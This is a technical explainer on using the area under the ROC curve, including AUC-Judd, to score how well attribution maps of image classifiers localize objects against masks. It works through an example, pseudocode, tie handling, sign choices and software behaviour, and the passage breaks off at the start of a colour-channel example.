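# Area under the ROC curve as a localization score for attribution maps, including AUC-Judd

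## Attribution maps, object masks and localization scores

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image a number that estimates how much that pixel contributed to a model's output. Many authors call it a saliency map or a heatmap. Different methods often produce different maps for the same image and model, so researchers need a way to compare them. One common test uses images in which the object's location is known. A map does well if its high values fall on the object.

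The area under the ROC curve summarizes this test in a single number. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is a standard way to measure how well a set of scores separates two groups, here the pixels inside and outside the object. An area of 1 means that every object pixel has a higher value than every background pixel, while random values give 0.5 on average. Researchers call the score AUC, AUROC or Pixel-AUROC. "Pixel AUC" is less ambiguous, because explanation researchers also use "AUC" for a different measurement.

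### Image classifiers and their attribution maps

An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class it has learned to recognise. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution method for such a classifier. The method takes an image of H by W pixels and a target class, and returns an H by W array. Each entry represents how important that location is to the target class's probability. By default, the target is the class with the highest probability.

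An image can have a different attribution map for each class. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of several sheep in which a popular network also found a cow. The map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, which the network had apparently mistaken for a cow.

Of the five methods that often appear in comparisons, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) describe three in *Finding the right XAI method*. The plain gradient method assigns each pixel the derivative of the model's output with respect to that pixel, which is how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. Integrated Gradients averages these gradients over a series of images that runs from a baseline, often an all-black image, to the real one, then multiplies the average at each pixel by the pixel's difference from the baseline. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the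 resulting maps.

Grad-CAM uses the output of a convolutional layer, which is a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, then adds the weighted grids together. XRAI (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) segments the image into overlapping regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients attribution per unit of area.

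The maps look different as a result. A Grad-CAM map has one value per cell of the coarse grid, so it cannot show anything finer than a cell (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026, *SVD-Fusion CAM*). It becomes a smooth blob when enlarged to the size of the image. Integrated Gradients gives a grainy scatter of points. With a black baseline, it also gives every black pixel a value of exactly zero, however much that pixel matters. Kapishnikov and colleagues show an example with a black beetle, where the high values fall on the bright background instead.

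### Masks and boxes

A ground-truth mask labels each pixel as inside or outside the region that the map should highlight. A bounding box is a cruder label, a rectangle drawn around the object. Unless the object is itself rectangular, the corners of the box contain background, and scoring a map against the box counts those corners as part of the object.

In *Utilizing Segment Anything Model For Assessing Localization of GRAD-CAM in Medical Imaging*, Kellener, Ngo and colleagues (2023) measured how scores differ between boxes and masks. They made Grad-CAM maps for 886 images of malaria-infected blood and scored each map against boxes that human annotators had drawn around infected cells, and against tighter masks that Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) drew from those boxes. Average precision, which is higher when a map has fewer background pixels among its highest values, fell from 0.298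 with boxes to 0.221 with masks. AUC-Judd, a variant of the ROC score from eye-tracking research, barely changed (0.783 with boxes, 0.785 with masks).

Kellener and colleagues say precision is higher with boxes because attribution that spills over the edge of a cell can still fall inside the box. That is probably part of the reason, but a smaller region lowers average precision even for a random map, so the difference does not measure spillage alone.

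Human annotators draw many of the masks. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that boxes and masks cost far more than a label for the whole image. This is one reason some datasets have only boxes. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, for instance, had masks for brain tumours but used boxes for everyday photographs.

Segmentation software can replace some of the drawing, but it has to suit the images. *SAIL* (2026), which deals with retinal scans, takes its reference masks from a program that outlines the retinal layers. Kellener and colleagues hoped to do without human annotation, but this failed on their medical images. Without boxes to guide it, SAM outlined parts of the brain that had nothing to do with the tumour, and whole blood cells where only a portion was infected.

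The last option is to build the data. *xaitimesynth* (2026) describes a software package that does this for time series, where the input elements are time points instead of pixels. The package generates the series, so it can produce the mask in the same step. The same approach works for images, because whoever pastes an object onto a background knows exactly which pixels belong to it.

In all these cases the mask shows where something is, but not whether the model relied on it, since a classifier may recognise an object partly by its surroundings.

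### Why one cut-off is not enough

A localization score measures the extent to which a map's high values lie inside the region. Bommer and colleagues treat localization as one of five properties worth testing in an explanation, along with faithfulness to the model, robustness, complexity, and sensitivity to changes in the model's parameters.

A straightforward way to score localization is to pick a cut-off, highlight every pixel whose attribution is at or above it, and compare the highlighted area with the mask. Researchers often compare the two using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one.

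No single value counts as "high" in every attribution map. Choe and colleagues observe that the largest and smallest values differ vastly from one image to the next, so researchers rescale each map before they apply a cut-off. Some divide by the largest value, while others also shift the smallest value to zero. Even after rescaling, a cut-off that suits one method may suit another badly.

Choe and colleagues studied models that learn to locate objects from whole-image labels alone. Published results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had risen from 43.6% to 48.7% over a few years, usually with a fixed cut-off of about 0.2. They then gave every method its own best cut-off and the same amount of annotated data for tuning, and the five newest methods showed no major improvement over CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Because the new protocol changed both the cut-off and the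 tuning data, it is unclear how much of the apparent progress came from the cut-off.

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, isolates the cut-off more cleanly. Aksoy compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, and computed the IoU with the lesion mask at several cut-offs. One of the seven was LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. These are the average scores for five of them:

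| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad (with Integrated Gradients) | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranks fourth at a cut-off of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, because the other methods' scores fall as the cut-off rises while its score stays the same. A constant score would be expected if the LIME maps had in effect only two levels, since every cut-off between them would highlight the same pixels. XRAI ranks first at 0.3, so the method someone recommended after testing a single cut-off would depend on which one they chose.

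Aksoy also reports swings of more than 200 percentage points, but these are weaker evidence than the change in which method ranks first. The largest swing, for Integrated Gradients, looks dramatic because it comes from dividing by an IoU of only 0.02.

To avoid relying on a single cut-off, Aksoy computes the IoU at 19 evenly spaced cut-offs and takes the area under the resulting curve. XRAI scores highest on this measure, with 0.184 against 0.141 for LIME. The score still depends on how a map's values are spread between 0 and 1, because the cut-offs are fixed. The ROC curve also removes this dependence, because its cut-offs are the map's own values, taken from highest to lowest, and only the order of the pixels matters.

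### Where the score came from

ROC analysis began in signal detection theory, which studies how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present in noise. An observer who says "yes" more readily detects more of the real signals but also raises more false alarms, and the ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. Psychologists used the theory to study perception, and it later became a central tool in medical diagnosis. By the late 1990s, machine learning researchers were recommending the area under the curve as a single number for judging classifiers.

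Tom Fawcett's tutorial "An introduction to ROC analysis" (2006) is a common reference for the method. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, lists its AUC metric under localisation and cites Fawcett as its source. It describes the metric as comparing the ranking of the attributions with a ground-truth mask.

The score also reached explanation research through eye tracking. Eye-tracking researchers also build "saliency maps", but theirs predict where people will look. In *Learning to Predict Where Humans Look* (2009), Judd, Ehinger and colleagues recorded the gaze of 15 people on 1,003 images. To measure how well people predict one another, they turned one viewer's fixations (the points where the gaze rested) into a map, treated the map as a classifier that labels each pixel as fixated or not, and drew an ROC curve against the fixations of the other 14. Agreement was strong,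 with the top 20% of one viewer's map containing 90% of the other viewers' fixations.

In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) call the area under this curve the most widely used metric in their field. They use the name AUC-Judd for the version that goes back to the 2009 work.

In 2019, Kapishnikov and colleagues scored attribution maps against ImageNet object masks using AUC, one of a set of metrics they took from a review of visual saliency detection. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses AUC-Judd for something close to its original purpose, comparing explanation maps with records of human gaze to measure how well the explanations match human perception. Kellener and colleagues instead applied AUC-Judd to masks and boxes.

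Object masks are a very different kind of data from eye fixations. In the eye-tracking benchmark that Bylinskii and colleagues describe, 39 people look at each image and typically make four to six fixations each, so an image has roughly 200 positive points. In contrast, a third of the skin lesions in Aksoy's study cover more than 80,000 pixels at the original resolution.

The same score is also used outside explanation research. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) reports it as Pixel-AUROC and calls it the standard threshold-free localization metric for MVTec-AD, a benchmark for finding defects in manufactured products.

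### The other "AUC": insertion and deletion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two measures that also sort the pixels by attribution and compute an area under a curve. The deletion test replaces the image's pixels with a constant colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's probability for the target class at each step. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, the probability drops sharply early on, so a small area is good. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good. Schinagl and colleagues write each area as the mean target probability over all the altered images.

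Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately designed both tests to work without a mask. A model might recognise cows by the grass around them, and a map that correctly showed this would score poorly against an outline of the cow. The drawback is that the model has to classify images unlike any it saw in training. If the restored pixels form an oval on a plain background, a classifier may label the image a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the blurred starting image to reduce this effect.

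Pixel AUC, by contrast, requires only an attribution map and an object mask, so once the map exists, the score can be computed without the model.

A single paper can use both kinds of area for purposes other than localization. *SAIL* uses AUROC to measure the accuracy of the classifier's diagnoses, and insertion and deletion AUC to measure the faithfulness of the maps. It uses other scores to measure localization against the retinal masks.

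The area under an insertion curve and the area under the ROC curve can rank methods differently. Kapishnikov and colleagues devised a variant of the insertion test that sharpens a blurred image region by region and plots the model's confidence against the amount of information restored. On this test, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than XRAI with one of their two networks (0.760 to 0.749) and lower with the other (0.703 to 0.720). Against the object masks, XRAI had a much wider lead, with an AUC of 0.836 to Grad-CAM's 0.742.

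## From a thresholded map to an ROC curve

To compute a pixel AUC, a program compares an attribution map with a mask at every useful threshold, plots the results as a curve and measures the area under it. The procedure uses only counting and simple arithmetic, and a 16-pixel map is enough to show it.

### Lining up the map and the mask

The map needs one number per pixel and the same height and width as the mask. Gradient methods give three numbers per pixel for a colour image, one for each channel, so researchers first combine these, for example by adding them. They also enlarge coarse maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, to the size of the mask.

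The program then flattens both arrays, writing the rows of each one after another as a single list. In the notation of *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes an attribution method based on game theory, an image of H by W pixels has d = HW entries, so the map becomes a list of d real numbers and the mask a list of d zeros and ones. The paper also takes the absolute value of each attribution and divides by the largest. By default, Quantus rescales the map by its maximum but keeps the signs. Dividing every value by the same positive number doesn't affect pixel AUC because the pixels stay in the same order, but taking absolute values can change that order.

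The entries can also be larger than pixels. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) explain a tumour classifier on tissue slides of up to 5.5 billion pixels. On these slides they compute the area with one entry for each 224×224-pixel patch, the unit the classifier takes as input.

### Counting pixels at one threshold

Here is a 4 by 4 map, with brackets around the four object pixels:

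```
  3     9    11     2
  8   [16]  [13]    5
 12   [15]  [10]    7
  1    14     6     4
```

The values run from 16 down to 1, and the object pixels rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th. The other 12 pixels are background.

A threshold highlights every pixel whose value is at or above it. Each pixel then belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether it is highlighted and whether it is part of the object. At a threshold of 12, the counts are:

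| | Highlighted | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Object pixels | 3 true positives (16, 15, 13) | 1 false negative (10) |
| Background pixels | 2 false positives (14, 12) | 10 true negatives |

Two rates summarize these counts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of object pixels that the threshold highlights, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of background pixels that it highlights:

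- TPR = TP / (TP + FN) = 3 / 4 = 0.75
- FPR = FP / (FP + TN) = 2 / 12 = 0.167

The denominators are the number of object pixels and the number of background pixels, so they stay the same at every threshold.

### Lowering the threshold

The program starts with a threshold above the highest value in the map, which highlights nothing, and lowers it through each distinct value. Bylinskii and colleagues call the highlighted area at each threshold a level set. A threshold between two consecutive values highlights the same pixels as the higher value, so the program can skip it.

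| Threshold | TP | FP | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 13 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.167 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 8 to 2 | 4 | 5 to 11 | 1 | 0.417 to 0.917 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a point on the ROC curve, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. The curve always runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In this example it is a staircase, because each new object pixel moves it up by 1/4 and each new background pixel moves it right by 1/12.

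*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) defines the curve as these points joined by straight lines. It counts a value as positive only if it is strictly above the threshold, while most software also counts values equal to the threshold. Both rules give the same points over a full sweep of thresholds.

The trapezoid rule adds up the area between neighbouring points. If one point is (FPR₁, TPR₁) and the next is (FPR₂, TPR₂), the strip between them has area (FPR₂ − FPR₁) × (TPR₁ + TPR₂) / 2. Vertical steps have no width and add nothing. The horizontal steps in the example are all 1/12 wide, and their heights are 2/4 at threshold 14, 3/4 at thresholds 12 and 11, and 1 at the nine thresholds from 9 down to 1. The pixel AUC is therefore

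(2/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 9) / 12 = 11/12 = 44/48 = 0.917.

Pairing each of the 4 object pixels with each of the 12 background pixels gives 48 pairs, and the object pixel has the higher value in 44 of them.

Some studies estimate the area less directly. Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, tested attribution maps for a network that detects whether a lung scan used a contrast agent, comparing the maps with masks made with the help of a clinical expert. They averaged the TPR and the FPR over the scans at each threshold, then took the mean height of the resulting points as the area.

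That mean is close to the area only if the points are evenly spaced along the FPR axis. In the 16-pixel example, the 16 points after (0, 0) have a mean height of 0.844, well below the area of 0.917, because too many of them lie at the left end, where the curve is still low. Brocki and colleagues' scores, which go up to 0.96, may therefore differ from the exact areas. They also use the same thresholds for every scan, so the result depends on how they rescale each map.

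### Computing the area with one sort

The simplest program rescans the whole map at every threshold. The scoring code in xaitimesynth's *Metrics* module does this, which is fast enough for a time series with a few hundred points. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and if all their values differ, the same approach needs about 2.5 billion comparisons.

Sorting the pixels once avoids this. The program then goes down the sorted list and updates the counts as it passes each value:

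```
function pixel_auc(map, mask):
    a = flatten(map)
    m = flatten(mask)
    P = number of ones in m        # object pixels
    N = number of zeros in m       # background pixels
    if P == 0 or N == 0:
        return undefined

    sort a from highest to lowest, reordering m to match
    TP = 0
    area = 0
    for each group of equal values in a:
        p = object pixels in the group
        q = background pixels in the group
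        area = area + q * (TP + p / 2)
        TP = TP + p
    return area / (P * N)
```

The line that updates the area applies the trapezoid rule to pixel counts. Each group adds a strip q wide whose height rises from TP to TP + p, so its average height is TP + p/2. Dividing by P × N at the end converts the counts to rates.

scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, uses the same method in *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*. The code sorts the scores, keeps one threshold per distinct value, adds a threshold at infinity so that the curve starts at (0, 0), and applies the trapezoid rule. By default, it also drops points in the middle of straight stretches, which reduces the example's 17 points to 8 without changing the area.

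scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* function does all of this in one call and accepts raw scores, so attributions do not have to be probabilities. The attribution library tint passes its true and estimated attributions straight to it. Flattening matters here. If the mask is still a two-dimensional array, the function treats each column as a separate label, computes an area for each column and averages them. In the 4 by 4 example the outer columns contain no object pixels, so the result would not be a number at all.

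xaitimesynth has a subtler weakness. Its code sorts the finished points by FPR before it adds up the area, using NumPy's default sort, which does not guarantee that points with equal FPR stay in order. On a long series this could shuffle the points on a vertical stretch of the curve and change the area. The points already come out in the right order, so the code could simply skip the sort.

### Pixels with equal values

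Pixels with the same value cross the threshold together. If a tied group has both object and background pixels, the curve moves up and right at once, which produces a sloped segment instead of separate vertical and horizontal steps.

Suppose a group of tied pixels has p object pixels and q background pixels. If the object pixels were ranked first, the curve would go up and then right, and the area under it would include the whole rectangle of p × q object-background pairs. If the background pixels were ranked first, the area would include none of that rectangle. Because the pixels are tied, the curve follows the rectangle's diagonal, so each pair gets half credit. In a constant map every pair is tied, so the curve is a single diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the area is 0.5.

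Ties can change the score considerably. If the 11 lowest values in the example all become zero, the object pixel with value 10 is tied with 10 background pixels. It used to rank above nine of them, for nine points, and now it gets half a point for each of the ten, for a total of five. The score falls from 44/48 to 40/48, or 0.833. If that object pixel had been the lowest in the map, the tie would have raised the score.

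A program that adds tied pixels one at a time gives an arbitrary score. Many sorting routines leave equal values in their original order, which for a flattened image runs from the top left to the bottom right. In that order, a constant 4 by 4 map scores 0.917 if the object is the 2 by 2 block in the top left corner, the same as the informative map above. If the object is in the bottom right corner, it scores 0.083. Grouping equal values prevents this. AUC-Judd instead adds a little random noise to break the ties.

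Comments in scikit-learn's code note that scores typically contain many tied values, and attribution maps have several sources of them:

- Clipping. Grad-CAM normally sets all negative values to zero, and researchers often do the same with other maps, so a large part of the image can end up at exactly zero.
- Segments. XRAI ranks whole regions of the image, so every pixel in a region has the same rank.
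- Rounding. A map saved as an ordinary 8-bit greyscale image has at most 256 different values. For a 224 by 224 image, that is an average of at least 196 pixels per value.
- Sparse methods. Some attribution methods look for an explanation that uses as few parts of the image as possible, and give the rest a value of zero.

Danese and colleagues faced the last of these in their own method, WaFR. WaFR hides random parts of an image and fits a sparse regression to the changes in the model's output, which often leaves many patches with identical values. To order the tied patches, they add a second estimate, which is the average output when a patch is visible minus the average when it is hidden. This estimate is different for almost every patch. They give it a weight of 0.15 so that it has little influence where the regression already separates the patches clearly.

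One of their experiments suggests how much the order of these leftover pixels can matter. On large images, WaFR first searches for small regions that affect the output, then uses the regression to rank everything else. On VisA, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with defects, removing the regression lowered the area from 0.916 to 0.796 but lowered the share of positive attribution inside the defect's bounding box by only 0.004. Ties probably don't explain the whole drop in area, since the regression also adds information about regions that the search did not examine closely.

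### Maps with only two values

Some maps have only two values, for example because someone has already applied a threshold. The LIME maps in Aksoy's comparison may have been like this.

A two-value map has only one threshold that separates any pixels. The ROC curve therefore goes in a straight line from (0, 0) to the point (FPR, TPR), and in another from there to (1, 1). The area under the first line is a triangle, FPR × TPR / 2. The area under the second is a trapezoid, (1 − FPR) × (TPR + 1) / 2. Adding them gives

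area = (FPR × TPR + TPR + 1 − FPR × TPR − FPR) / 2 = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2.

For instance, a cut-off of 10 in the 16-pixel example highlights all four object pixels and three background pixels. TPR is 1 and FPR is 0.25, so the area is 0.875. No single cut-off gives a larger area on this map, but the full ranking gives 0.917.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, warns that the area can be misleading in this situation because it depends heavily on how the software joins the points. If the software uses steps that move right before they move up, the area is TPR × (1 − FPR), which is 0.75 for the same cut-off. This version gives no credit for ties, so a constant map scores zero. Attribution maps are usually scored with the straight-line version, which gives a constant map the same score as the average random map. With straight lines, most of a two-value map's score can come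 from half credit for ties. For example, a map that highlights one of four object pixels and no background scores 0.625, of which 0.375 comes from tied pairs.

### Empty and full masks

TPR is zero divided by zero if the mask contains no object pixels, and so is FPR if the mask covers the whole image. In both cases there are no pairs of object and background pixels to compare, so the score is undefined.

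Such masks arise easily. Photographs of flawless products have no defect to outline, and a tight crop may contain only the object. Shrinking a mask to a coarser grid can also erase a small object.

Software handles these cases differently. scikit-learn's function used to stop with an error, but since December 2024 it has returned NaN ("not a number") with a warning, according to the release notes, *Version 1.6* (2024). xaitimesynth returns 0.5. The chemistry library scikit-fingerprints lets the user choose between an error, NaN and a fixed value (*skfp.metrics.auroc score*).

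The choice affects any average over images. TorchUncertainty's *SegmentationBinaryAUROC*, for example, computes an area for each image and reports the mean. Suppose a method averages 0.9 on 80 images with defects, and the test set also has 20 images without defects. If the software assigns 0.5 to each image with an empty mask, the overall mean is 0.82. If it returns NaN for those images, an ordinary mean is also NaN, but a mean that skips them is 0.9.

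With xaitimesynth, this can happen even when every example contains a pattern. The package scores each dimension of a time series separately and by default averages over all of them. If the pattern appears in only one of three dimensions, the other two dimensions have empty masks and score 0.5 each. A perfect attribution map then gets (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.667. Scoring only the dimensions that contain the pattern gives the expected 1.

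## What the area means and which changes to the map alter it

The pixel AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen object pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen background pixel, with a tie counting as half. Most of the score's behaviour follows from this, including which changes to a map affect it.

### Counting pairs of pixels

The staircase in the 16-pixel example shows why the area and the probability are equal. Each background pixel adds a horizontal step 1/12 wide, at a height equal to the fraction of object pixels that rank above it. The area under the steps is therefore the average of this fraction over all background pixels, which is the fraction of object-background pairs in which the object pixel ranks higher.

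| Object pixel | Background pixels below it | Background pixels above it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | none |
| 15 | 12 | none |
| 13 | 11 | 14 |
| 10 | 9 | 14, 12, 11 |

The second column adds up to 44 of the 48 pairs, or 0.917, the same as the area under the curve.

For P object pixels with values x₁, …, x_P and N background pixels with values y₁, …, y_N, the formula is

AUC = (1 / PN) × Σᵢ Σⱼ S(xᵢ, yⱼ),

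where S is 1 if xᵢ > yⱼ, 1/2 if they are equal and 0 if xᵢ < yⱼ. The double sum is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. It can also be computed from ranks. Number the pixels from lowest to highest, add up the object pixels' ranks, and subtract P(P + 1)/2, the smallest total that P pixels can have. In the example the values are already ranks, so U = (16 + 15 + 13 + 10) − 10 = 44.

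Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their example, a reader rated 51 abnormal and 58 normal brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each abnormal scan with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the same rating in 310. Counting each tie as half, the score is (2,487 + 155) / 2,958 = 0.893. The trapezoid rule gives the same area.

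### What high, middling and low scores mean

A score of 1 means that no pair is out of order. The score is not the percentage of highlighted pixels that are on the object. The example scores 0.917, but the highest threshold that captures the whole object highlights seven pixels, three of which are background.

Constant maps score 0.5, as do random ones on average, but a map strongly related to the object can also score 0.5. If the four object pixels held ranks 1, 2, 15 and 16, the top two would each outrank all 12 background pixels and the bottom two would outrank none. The score would be 24/48, or 0.5, even though the two highest and two lowest values are all on the object.

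A score below 0.5 means that background pixels tend to rank higher. Reversing the order of a map turns a score of A into 1 − A, so the 16-pixel example would drop from 0.917 to 0.083. A very low score can therefore come from a sign error in the code, or from a model that relies on the surroundings. Researchers should decide whether high or low values count as important before they see the scores. If they reverse every map that scores below 0.5, even random maps will average more than 0.5.

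### The cost of a misplaced pixel

A background pixel forms one wrongly ordered pair with each object pixel that has a lower value. In the example, the background pixel with value 14 is higher than two object pixels, so it forms two such pairs. The background pixels with values 12 and 11 form one each, and the other nine form none.

Suppose the lowest background pixel rises from 1 to 17. It now outranks all four object pixels, and the score falls from 44/48 to 40/48, or 0.833. If it rises only to 9.5, it is still below every object pixel and the score does not change. Bylinskii and colleagues observed the same pattern in eye-tracking research, where high-ranked false positives lower the AUC most and low-valued ones have little effect.

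The area depends on how the background pixels rank relative to the object pixels, so low attribution spread over the whole background does not reduce it if every object pixel has a higher value. If part of the object has the lowest values in the map, however, the same background attribution reduces the area, because each pair of an object pixel and a higher-valued background pixel counts as misranked.

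The score falls fairly steadily as a map misses more of the object. Bylinskii and colleagues took maps of real fixations and set a random share of the above-average pixels to zero. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.85 with 25% of these pixels removed, 0.77 with 50% and 0.67 with 75%. Two of the other measures they tested, which heavily penalize a zero where people looked, were already below chance with 25% removed.

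### Changes that leave the score the same

Multiplying every value by 10, adding a constant, or squaring a map with no negative values leaves the pixel AUC unchanged. So does applying any strictly increasing function g, because g(x) is greater than g(y) exactly when x is greater than y, so every pair of pixels compares the same way as before.

The score therefore does not measure contrast. A map with 0.51 on every object pixel and 0.49 on every background pixel scores 1, the same as a map with 1 and 0. The first map would look uniformly grey if displayed on a scale from 0 to 1. Bylinskii and colleagues compared eight eye-tracking measures, of which only the AUC and a variant called shuffled AUC are unaffected by every order-preserving change to the map.

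Capping very high values is slightly different because it creates ties. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a study of medical images, caps attributions at the 99.9th percentile so that outliers do not dominate the results, and evaluates the maps with the area under the precision-recall curve and the mean squared error. A cap can change the squared error substantially, but it would barely affect a pixel AUC. In a 224 by 224 image with 5,000 object pixels, the cap ties about 50 pixels, which can change the score by at most the equivalent of about 312 pairs out of more than 225 million.

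The score also ignores where pixels are within each region. It uses only the list of object values and the list of background values, so swapping two background pixels has no effect. In the 16-pixel example, the background pixel with value 14 touches the object, but swapping it with the 2 in the top right corner would leave the score at 0.917. On a real image, a high value just outside the mask lowers the score as much as an equally ranked value in a far corner, although the first may come from a slightly inaccurate outline and the second may mean that the model relies on a watermark.

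The shape of the highlights doesn't affect the score either. A map that marks half of the object as one solid patch scores the same as one that marks it as dots scattered over the whole object, if the values are the same. The values in the 16-pixel example can be rearranged in 4! × 12!, or about 11.5 billion, ways without moving any across the edge of the mask. All of these arrangements score 0.917, though a person would find some much easier to read than others.

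Of the eight measures that Bylinskii and colleagues compared, only Earth Mover's Distance takes distance into account. It treats a map as piles of earth and computes the least work needed to turn it into the target, so a near miss is penalized less than a distant one. It is slow to compute, and when people look at several places, it can favour a map that highlights a spot between those places.

### Positive and negative attributions

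Many methods produce both positive and negative values, which in principle mark evidence for and against the class. A researcher can rank the pixels by their signed values, by their absolute values, or by their values after setting the negative ones to zero.

Suppose four object pixels have attributions of 8, 7, −7 and −8, and 12 background pixels have small values, half of them positive and half negative. The scores are:

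| Treatment of signs | Pairs won (ties count half) | Pixel AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Keep signs | 24 of 48 | 0.500 |
| Set negatives to zero | 30 of 48 | 0.625 |
| Take absolute values | 48 of 48 | 1.000 |

Brocki and colleagues found gaps almost as large in their 2022 study of lung scans with and without contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels stand out. They chose an easy task so that experts could say where they would look. Their network, a ResNet-50, was correct on 99.4% of the test slices. The expert masks for 290 slices covered 3.6% of a slice on average.

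The study compared seven methods. Besides the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, it included:

- Squared SmoothGrad, which squares the gradients before averaging them and so never gives a negative value.
- Integrated Gradients with both a black and a white baseline.
- Expected Gradients, which uses training images as baselines.
- Deconvolution, which runs a mirrored version of the network from the output back to the pixels.

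The researchers also ran a test that does not use the masks. They replaced pixels in steps of 2.5%, once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up, and measured the network's accuracy at each step. Their "fidelity" score is the area between the two accuracy curves. It is large if accuracy drops quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first but stays high when the lowest-ranked are replaced first. The table shows fidelity multiplied by 10.

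| Method | AUC, signed | AUC, absolute | Fidelity, signed | Fidelity, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.96 | 0.96 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.92 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.67 | 0.87 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
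| Deconvolution | 0.71 | 0.81 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

Taking absolute values raised the AUC of every method that produces negative values and changed their order. Deconvolution fell from second to last, and Integrated Gradients rose from last to joint third. The study's areas are approximate.

The signed result for Integrated Gradients looks like the example with object pixels at both ends of the ranking. Brocki and colleagues report saddle points in the signed ROC curves. A curve would have this shape if it rose early for the strongly positive object pixels, flattened, and rose again near the end for the strongly negative ones.

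The sign of a gradient can mislead. If the network relies on a pixel being dark, making it brighter lowers the class score, so an important pixel gets a negative value. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference from the baseline, which should correct for this, so the researchers were surprised that it improved so much. They point to earlier work in which attribution methods usually got the sign right for a simple digit classifier but often got it wrong for a more complex model trained on ImageNet.

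The fidelity test supports this explanation. Removing the most negative pixels first quickly lowered accuracy for several methods, but accuracy should have held steady if those pixels were evidence against the correct answer. The evidence is imperfect because the removed pixels were painted white in scans without contrast agent. The network might treat white areas as contrast-filled vessels, so the added white could account for some of the lost accuracy.

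Even with absolute values, some methods rank differently on AUC and fidelity. The two SmoothGrad variants rank highest on both, but Integrated Gradients is joint third on AUC and last on fidelity. A network may use only a few of the pixels that an expert would look at, or use pixels outside the outline, and this mismatch affects all mask-based scores.

Absolute values do not always help. A background pixel that counts strongly against the class, with a value of −20 for example, is at the bottom of a signed ranking but may rank highest with absolute values. Another test by Brocki and colleagues averaged attributions over image regions and measured their overlap with the mask. With absolute values, Expected Gradients fell from 0.55 to 0.42, while Integrated Gradients rose from 0.36 to 0.63.

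In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) propose Dual-Polarity Precision, which rewards positive attributions inside the mask and negative ones outside it. This makes sense only if the signs are reliable, and the lung scan results suggest they may not be.

Software settings can determine how signs are handled without the user noticing. Quantus keeps the signs by default and returns a separate score for each image, but the usage example in its documentation turns on absolute values and turns off rescaling. Turning on absolute values has no effect in that example because the code has already taken the absolute value of each gradient. If someone copies those settings to score Integrated Gradients, the change in sign handling could matter as much as it did for the lung scans.

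### Combining colour channels

A gradient method gives each pixel of a colour image three attributions, and researchers also have to choose how to combine them. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024), which deals with images of grain, compares the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value, and the root mean square. It warns that the choice can change the meaning of the explanation, since the last two discard the sign.

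The choice can also change the ranking. Here are two object pixels and one background pixel:

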